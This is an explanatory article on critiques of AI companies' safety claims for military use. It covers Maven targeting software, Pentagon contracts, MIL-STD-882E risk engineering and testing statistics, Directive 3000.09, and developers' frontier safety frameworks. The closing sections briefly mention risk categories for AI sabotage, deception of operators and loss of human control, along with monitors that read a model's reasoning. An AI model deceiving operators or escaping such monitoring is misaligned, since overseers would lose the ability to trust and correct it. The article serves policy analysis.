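# Critiques of AI developers' safety claims in military and defense use

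## How general-purpose AI models came into military use

Since 2024 the leading American AI companies have supplied armed forces and intelligence agencies with models closely related to those behind their public chatbots, and they describe these models as safe for the work. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a contract with the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025. The company said its safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications". Critics reply that the companies offer the wrong kind of evidence. The best known are Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West, a policy researcher, both of the AI Now Institute, a US research institute that studies the social effects of AI. The institute argues that judging a military system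 requires evidence that it is fit for a particular job in particular conditions, and that this evidence is missing for AI in war.

The models at issue are foundation models, large AI models that a company trains on a broad range of text, images and other data and that it or its customers then adapt to many tasks. They include the models behind Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Large language models, which read and write text, do most of the military work that companies have publicly described. Earlier military AI was narrower. A program that identifies trucks in drone video has one task, and a tester can count how often it mistakes a tractor for a truck, but a language model will attempt almost any task a user types in, so the tester must first decide which tasks to measure. Companies narrow their models by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, specialized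 dataset. In its Pentagon contract, Anthropic agreed to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data.

Much of the work involves handling information. When Anthropic and Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies, brought Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies in November 2024, they said it could review documents, process large amounts of data and find patterns in it. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), which introduced versions of Claude for classified settings, added strategic planning, threat assessment, and reading foreign languages and dialects. OpenAI (2024) proposed using AI for translation, summaries, logistics and studying civilian harm. Scale AI, a data and AI contractor, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which can help plan operations and analyze an adversary's weak points, according to *Big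 AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles in support of the strikes on Iran. The defense analyst Vincent Carchidi cites the report in Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* but cautions that it remains unclear how much Claude's output influenced the military's actions.

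### From detection to strike

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends options, such as possible targets, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment in the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker points out that militaries and governments have not agreed on what such phrases require in practice. She led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in 2025.

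The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated how a target moves through its main targeting software, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the steps in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Computer-vision software, which recognizes objects in images, scans live satellite or drone video and puts a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. Somebody then has to decide whether the object is worth striking, which requires a commander to know where friendly forces and civilians are. Once the user selects the target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons in the area and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike, then watches its effects through surveillance feeds.

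A person acts several times in this sequence, but software has already filtered most of what that person sees. A system can also leave people much less to do and still count as decision support. Tamara Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, published by the defense publisher Janes, reports that parts of Palantir's platform can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. The report draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. This is still decision support by the definitions above, since a person approves the target, though that approval may be the person's only remaining task.

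### Maven Smart System

The software in those demonstrations originated in Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort drone footage and, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, to find possible militant hideouts for attack. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir took its place, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion.

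Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven, puts drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map, and lets a user take a target from detection to strike without changing programs. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said that before such tools, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. More than 20,000 people reportedly used the system in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

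In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison measures output per person, not how many of the targets were correct. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigor, but gives no error rate to support the claim about rigor. Its account rests largely on the Pentagon's demonstrations, Palantir's documentation and interviews with people who worked on the project, so it is better evidence of what the system is built to do than of how well it does it.

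Language models came to Maven after computer vision, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects outside developers' models to the customer's data. One of the platform's tools, Maven Threads, lets users analyze documents they upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, gives them interactive assistants with access to the organization's information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. They can also help an analyst interpret an adversary's intentions and draw up courses of action. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next.

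In these uses the language model processes sensor data for a person who makes the decision. It cannot fire a weapon, and its mistakes would affect a strike only if someone accepted them. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is a single estimate, and it again concerns speed. Claude was the model used this way when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms in early 2026.

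### How the developers entered defense work

Google set its first rules on military use of its AI in 2018, the year it left Maven. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. It also said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. OpenAI went further, banning "military and warfare" outright in its usage policies.

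OpenAI's ban on military use lasted until January 10, 2024. Sam Biddle's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (The Intercept, 2024) reported that the company's new policy still forbade using its service to harm people or develop weapons, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted clarity and the freedom to discuss national security projects that fit its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Khlaaf, who then worked at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI had moved from a plain prohibition to "flexibility and compliance with the law", and that much of warfare is lawful. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman thought the new wording left room for work on military infrastructure, as long as it wasn't counted as weapons development.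 Shoker, who was at OpenAI at the time, confirms that the ban was complete and calls the new wording light on specifics.

By October 2024 OpenAI had an internal procedure to go with the new wording, under which its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use against the company's policies and a set of stated values. In November Meta opened its Llama models to defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. That month Claude also became available on a Palantir system accredited for Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security category for information up to "secret". According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In their press release, Anthropic and Palantir said that Claude would help officials decide while "preserving their decision-making authorities", which amounts to a promise of decision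 support.

Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the company's post announcing the change, replaced the old principles with three general tenets and no list of applications Google would refuse. Google cited global competition for AI leadership and its belief that democracies should lead, and it kept a commitment to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The same post that loosened Google's limits on military use also announced a stricter version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, with new provisions against model theft and against AI that deceives its operators.

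Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025. It said that they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and that they "refuse less" when users give them classified material. Agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. The announcement included no error rates for the language skills, intelligence analysis or planning it advertised.

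Ten days later OpenAI received a Pentagon award of up to $200 million, with just under $2 million committed at the start. OpenAI (2025) described a pilot to transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations", with better access to health care for service members, simpler handling of acquisition data and support for cyber defense. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) described prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions can be accurate, since the notice sets the scope of the agreement and OpenAI was naming examples within it, but someone who read only OpenAI's version would not have learned that warfighting was in scope. OpenAI did say that every use had to comply with its usage policies, and in a statement carried by Breaking Defense (2025), its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan,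 described a framework for developing and testing other kinds of support.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for mission areas that the office's head, Doug Matty, said included warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The office said it was already supplying generative models through Maven. Google's isolated cloud systems were authorized for secret and top-secret work, according to Kelly's *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI also used the occasion to offer its products for sale, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). In September, Senator Elizabeth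 Warren's office published a letter objecting to the xAI award and citing Grok's record of misinformation and antisemitic posts (*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025).

The widest release came on December 9, when Google Cloud (2025) announced that Gemini would be the first model on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon site for unclassified work by 3 million civilian and military personnel. Versions of Grok and ChatGPT came later.

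### What the parties want

The Pentagon wants to acquire many general-purpose AI models quickly. In a message to staff reported by Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented GenAI.mil as a step toward "mass AI adoption". Officials were more cautious in November 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, said that most available models were not mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. Carchidi interprets the 2026 dispute with Anthropic as a sign that Pentagon leaders now care more about full access to the technology than about its reliability, though he does not think they are indifferent to reliability.

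The developers want to supply governments with AI and keep some say over how it is used. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that democracies have to stay ahead in AI. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI published principles for these partnerships and supported legislation on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk uses, arguing that companies should not settle these questions alone. Shoker, however, thinks the companies keep their military policies vague to leave their leaders' options open.

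International lawyers approach military AI through the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and call off attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. These duties bind states and the people who fight for them, so a commander who approves a target that software recommended still has them. Lawyers therefore ask whether a commander using a decision-support system has the information and time to fulfill these duties.

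In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal argue that policymakers have focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected military intelligence and targeting, where AI is already in use. The precedent they fear is Gospel and Lavender, systems that the Israeli military has used to generate targets in Gaza, though they grant that neither is a foundation model. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial foundation models. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West call for foundation models to meet the same assurance requirements as other defense systems, with acceptable risk levels set by someone other than the industry. The AI Now Institute sees a strong case for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is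 evidence that meets that standard.

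## What safety means for a military system

The assurance requirements that Khlaaf and Myers West want foundation models to meet come from system safety, an engineering discipline that developed around missiles and aircraft. Its practitioners study how a whole system, meaning the equipment, software, crew and their procedures in a particular setting, could hurt people without anyone intending it. They then reduce the risk until an authorized official accepts what is left. AI developers use some of the same vocabulary, and critics accuse them of changing its meaning.

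*System Safety* (2012), the Department of Defense standard usually called MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event, or mishap, causing death, injury, illness, environmental damage, or loss of equipment or property. For example, a gun that protects an air base against small drones might rely on a program that uses radar and cameras to classify approaching objects, in airspace that friendly helicopters also use. One hazard is that the program can mistake a friendly helicopter for a hostile drone, and the mishap would be the gun shooting the helicopter down. The same classification error would endanger nobody if the program only counted aircraft for a logbook.

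Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. A risk threshold is the level above which the people in charge must act and below which they may accept the risk. For example, the air force that owns the gun might refuse to switch it on unless the chance of hitting a friendly aircraft is below one in a million per year.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated use. For the gun, the evidence would include trial records, analysis of the code and the findings of reviewers who do not answer to the program's manager. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) calls for independent review teams whose members have no organizational, professional or personal ties to the program office that could sway them.

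A safety case arranges such evidence into an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. At the air base, the argument might be that every friendly helicopter carries a working transponder, that an interlock blocks the gun whenever a transponder replies, and that the interlock worked in all its trials, so the gun will not fire on friendly helicopters there. If the army moved the same gun next to a civilian airport, the argument would no longer hold, because aircraft there lack military transponders.

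The last of these terms, TEVV, stands for test and evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, for instance whether the gun's program detects the required share of drones in recorded radar data. Validation checks whether the system does its job, in this case whether a tired crew can use it at night, under jamming, to stop drones without hitting anything else. The Pentagon tests systems during development and again in realistic operating conditions. A separate manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A Department of Defense (2026) guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems recommends assurance cases, adversarial testing, quantified risks and certification by task.

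### MIL-STD-882, step by step

The 2012 text remains in force with one amendment, Change 1, which the Pentagon issued in September 2023 to bring civilian harm into the standard. The list of alterations in Hales (2023), *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, includes no change to the ratings of severity and probability. The briefing also describes plans for a successor, MIL-STD-882F, but a test center's May 1, 2026 supplement to the U.S. Air Force's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) still uses 882E with Change 1. The standard has no guidance specific to machine learning.

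When a contract calls for the document, the company must follow its core process. The more detailed analyses at the back apply only if the contract names them.

The process has eight steps. A program first documents its approach and sets up a hazard tracking system, a running record that both the contractor and the government can see. It then identifies hazards by examining the hardware, the software, the ways people interact with them, the intended use and the operating environment, so engineers cannot finish this step without knowing what the system is for.

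Next they rate each hazard. The severity scale has four categories:

- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
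- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one lost work day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: an injury or illness without a lost work day, minimal environmental damage, or a loss under $100,000.

Engineers combine severity with probability to get a risk level:

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
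|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, Eliminated, covers hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard to that level. Most of the numbers are examples from an appendix. A program may use others if it documents them, or use verbal descriptions when it lacks data. Every numerical probability also needs a denominator, such as missile firings, flight hours or years of service, and the Air Force supplement calls a probability meaningless without one.

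The matrix has some odd features. A hazard that could kill someone never falls below Medium, however unlikely it is, so someone always has to sign to accept the risk. One death and a thousand deaths receive the same severity rating. The Remote probability level covers both a mishap expected once in 2,000 firings and one expected once in 900,000.

Suppose engineers estimate a 1 in 500 chance per year that the gun at the air base will shoot down a friendly helicopter. This is a catastrophic mishap of Occasional probability, so the risk is High. The engineers must then look for ways to reduce it, which the standard ranks by effectiveness. The most effective is a design without the hazard, such as a jammer in place of the gun. The second is a change to the design, such as a mount that cannot point the barrel into the helicopters' approach path. Engineered devices such as the transponder interlock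 are third, and warnings such as an alarm in the crew's headsets are fourth. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment are last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical.

The Air Force supplement gives the probability of human error in safety-critical applications as 0.001 to 0.1. It concludes that when a major safeguard depends on a person, engineers may not rate the mishap below probability level C, which is Occasional in MIL-STD-882E. A gun with only its crew's judgment to protect the helicopters would therefore stay at High on the standard's matrix. The rule applies to only one test center, but it shows that safety engineers treat a human check as a component with a failure rate.

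Once the program has chosen its safeguards, it must verify that they are in place and show that they work. Before anyone faces the hazard, an official accepts the remaining risk in writing. In the military's main purchasing system, a service's top acquisition executive signs for High risks, the executive in charge of a group of programs signs for Serious ones, and the program's own manager signs for the rest. Representatives of the troops who will use the system must agree to any High or Serious risk. One center of the U.S. Air Force (2023) keeps a database of the High and Serious risks its executives have accepted. Hales reports that a Pentagon working group examined 31 civilian standards as possible replacements for MIL-STD-882E and found one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that standard partly because it did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard.

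The last step continues for as long as the system is in service. New software, new users or a new mission can change the risk, and if a known risk turns out to be higher than rated, an official has to accept it again.

### Software that acts and software that informs

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of similar valves, but according to MIL-STD-882E, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The standard therefore sets the amount of checking developers must do according to how much control the software has and how bad a mishap could be. The table gives the requirements for software that could contribute to a death.

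| Software control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no assured way for anyone to detect an error and intervene | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | Same as category 1 |
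| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or supplies critical information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
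| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | None |

Software that acts alone must therefore meet the strictest requirements, while software that informs an operator usually has lighter ones. How much lighter depends on the safeguards around the software. A program that recommends targets seems to belong in category 3 because it supplies critical information for a critical decision, but that category assumes several independent ways to catch an error. If the operator sees only what the program has selected and has no other source to check it against, that assumption fails, so the label "decision support" does not settle how much checking a program needs.

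Under the standard, required work that developers skip counts as a risk. For software in the most critical group, the program manager must record a High risk, then either pay for the missing analysis or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

An appendix adds a rule of thumb that rates a software defect by how many interlocks or human actions could still prevent a catastrophe. The risk is High if none remain, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain. By this guidance, a defect that shows an operator the wrong target would be a Serious risk if the operator's approval is the last check before a strike.

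### Safety Integrity Levels

Civilian industries such as chemicals and rail often state the reliability they need from a safeguard as a Safety Integrity Level, or SIL. The scale comes from IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. For a safeguard that has to act only now and then, the levels set how often it must work when something triggers it:

- Level 1: 90 to 99 percent of the time.
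- Level 2: 99 to 99.9 percent.
- Level 3: 99.9 to 99.99 percent.
- Level 4: more than 99.99 percent.

For safeguards that work continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. Each level also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the safeguard, so a good test score alone is not enough to meet it.

A Safety Integrity Level rates one defined protective function, such as blocking a gun from firing when a friendly transponder replies. In that example, the level covers the whole chain from the antenna to the firing circuit. A language model that answers 99.9 percent of a set of mixed questions correctly could still make only errors that get people killed. It has not reached Level 3, because nobody has specified what it must prevent, what triggers it or which errors are dangerous.

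### How many trials are enough

If the interlock fails in a fraction *p* of the cases where it should act, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials that an interlock with a failure rate of *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*.

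Showing that a failure rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.01 percent, the entry point to Level 4, takes about 30,000, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If the interlock fails once during testing, the number of trials needed rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, or about 475 for the 1 percent claim.

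The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If the interlock passes 300 trials in clear weather but does a tenth of its real work in dust storms, where it fails one time in five, its true failure rate is at least 2 percent, twice the upper limit the trials seemed to establish. War makes the problem worse because an enemy will look for conditions that break the system. Repeating one scenario adds little evidence, since a program that always gives the same answer to the same input will pass every time if it passes once. Any change to the software also puts the earlier trials in doubt, unless engineers can show that the change did not affect the function tested.

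Few programs can stage 30,000 realistic engagements, let alone 3 million. This is one practical reason why MIL-STD-882E calls for analysis of the software's design as well as tests, and why engineers prefer simple interlocks that they can analyze completely.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over force and also sets engineering conditions. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, whichever purchasing route a program uses. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. It must also show that the weapon keeps its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and that it stops or requests operator input if it cannot.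 The directive cites MIL-STD-882E for system safety. Operators need controls they can understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, are exempt from this review. Several defensive systems are also exempt, including supervised weapons that protect manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by incoming objects. The imaginary gun might well be exempt. Exempt weapons still have to meet the testing requirements. A substantial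 change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or environment requires a new review.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't state any. Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, noted that the 2023 revision required measures that "provide sufficient confidence" in performance, where the earlier version required measures that "ensure" it. He called this a softer requirement but left open how much difference it would make in practice (Scharre 2023). The new wording is more accurate, because trials can never ensure performance, as the 3/*p* rule shows. But without a number, the approving officials decide how much confidence is sufficient.

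The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapons. It covers semi-autonomous weapons whose own software finds and ranks targets for an operator, but it may not cover a separate intelligence program that recommends targets, because such a program is not obviously part of a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones. It urges the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that officials cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and that the existing definitions need an update.

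The U.S. military services must also have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they plan to buy or modify for consistency with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. Many other countries have a similar duty under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. Lawyers ask, for instance, whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. Engineers who have met a reliability requirement may not have considered either question. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the targeting question depends on test results, so weak testing also weakens the legal review.

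### The British rules

British rules rely more heavily on the safety case. Defence Standard 00-056, which the Ministry of Defence writes into contracts, expects the contractor to argue, with evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It rests on the principle in British safety law that those responsible must make risks to life as low as reasonably practicable. The standard has no separate regime for AI, so the contractor's argument has to cover a learned model like any other part of the system. A companion, Defence Standard 00-055, covers software and other programmable parts.

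The ministry added rules for AI in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936, its directive on dependable AI. Existing safety and legal duties still apply, and project teams must also assess ethical risk against the ministry's five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each major defense organization appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and the most serious ethical risks go to higher levels for a decision. Like the American directive, the publication sets no single error rate for all systems. It applies to AI across defense, including software outside weapons, so it covers decision support more clearly than Directive 3000.09 does.

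### Where this tradition falls short

System safety only partly accounts for the fact that weapons are meant to do harm. MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap in terms of *unintentional* death, injury or damage, so killing an enemy as intended is not a mishap. Directive 3000.09 likewise aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which include civilian losses beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. These definitions work well for a missile that strays off course, but less well for one that hits the building the commander selected when the intelligence about that building was wrong. Whether engineers look for that hazard depends on whether they count the software that supplied the intelligence as part of the system.

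Change 1 narrowed the gap. It defined civilian harm, including damage to civilian property, and told programs to identify any requirements for reducing it. The Pentagon plan behind the change gave only features of munitions as examples, such as the ability to render a weapon safe, abort it after launch or set it to a smaller explosive yield. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, a briefing by two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024) take a wider view and include AI targeting tools, better sensors and automated no-strike lists among the ways engineering could protect civilians. This is a reasonable hope, but the briefing has no measurements of how well such tools protect civilians.

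The level of acceptable risk also depends on the situation. MIL-STD-882E defines system safety as the pursuit of acceptable risk within the limits of military effectiveness, time and cost. A commander whose base comes under drone attack every night may sensibly switch on a gun that would be forbidden on a training range. Directive 3000.09 allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the testing requirements or the services' duty of legal review. The pressure to move faster is constant. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A formal process records who accepted which risk, though it cannot remove this pressure.

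Systems have also passed through these processes and then killed the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Patriot was a mature weapon that had been tested for years. British investigators found that it had mistaken the Tornado for a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and that its rules for recognizing such missiles were too broad.

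A safety case can fail as well. In 2006 a fuel leak set fire to a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified when it handed over its part of the work in 2004. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than 30 years.

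## What developers' safety frameworks measure

Engineers who follow MIL-STD-882E start from a system in a particular setting and look for ways it could hurt people, while the leading AI developers start from abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Each developer publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists such abilities, explains how the company tests its models for them, and commits the company to certain steps if a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon.

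Three of these frameworks belong to major Pentagon suppliers. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 17. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was replacing it after a breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and after OpenAI's new model Astra neared the highest cybersecurity threshold.

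| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; automated AI research and loss of human control |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function", not named |
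| Check on the decision | The board and a trust receive the decision, and must approve it if it leans on comparisons with competitors | A board committee can review it, and the board can reverse it | Internal review, without details |

### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, the harm would not have been possible with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or irreparable.

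Each tracked ability has two thresholds. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it could create an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal.

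Every covered model goes through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper ones, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI may not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

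OpenAI had to apply this rule in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It moved tests into isolated environments, set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security review, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its tighter security requirements. By September 1, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) it credits stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The pause was narrower than the halt in the 2025 text, unless the tighter requirements count as the missing standard. Still, the frameworks are more than publicity, because a threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance changed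 what its staff did within a day.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the one for weapons of mass destruction if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Staff run early warning tests and set an alert threshold below the level so that they have time to respond. Google DeepMind may release a model that has reached the level only after an internal body has accepted the remaining risk, based on a document called a safety case. That body may consider how many people will have access and whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker protections. An analysis on Substack, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new, lower warning levels but called the governance section thin and the external accountability limited.

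### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research center on AI governance.

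The rewrite of February 24, 2026 replaced the promise with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its current protections against help with biological weapons. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that this is a collective action problem, because if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

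The company also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must discuss the absolute risk left after safeguards, and the company must disclose every redaction. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions hide important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, can request a review in other cases. Later versions made smaller changes. The April 2026 version clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

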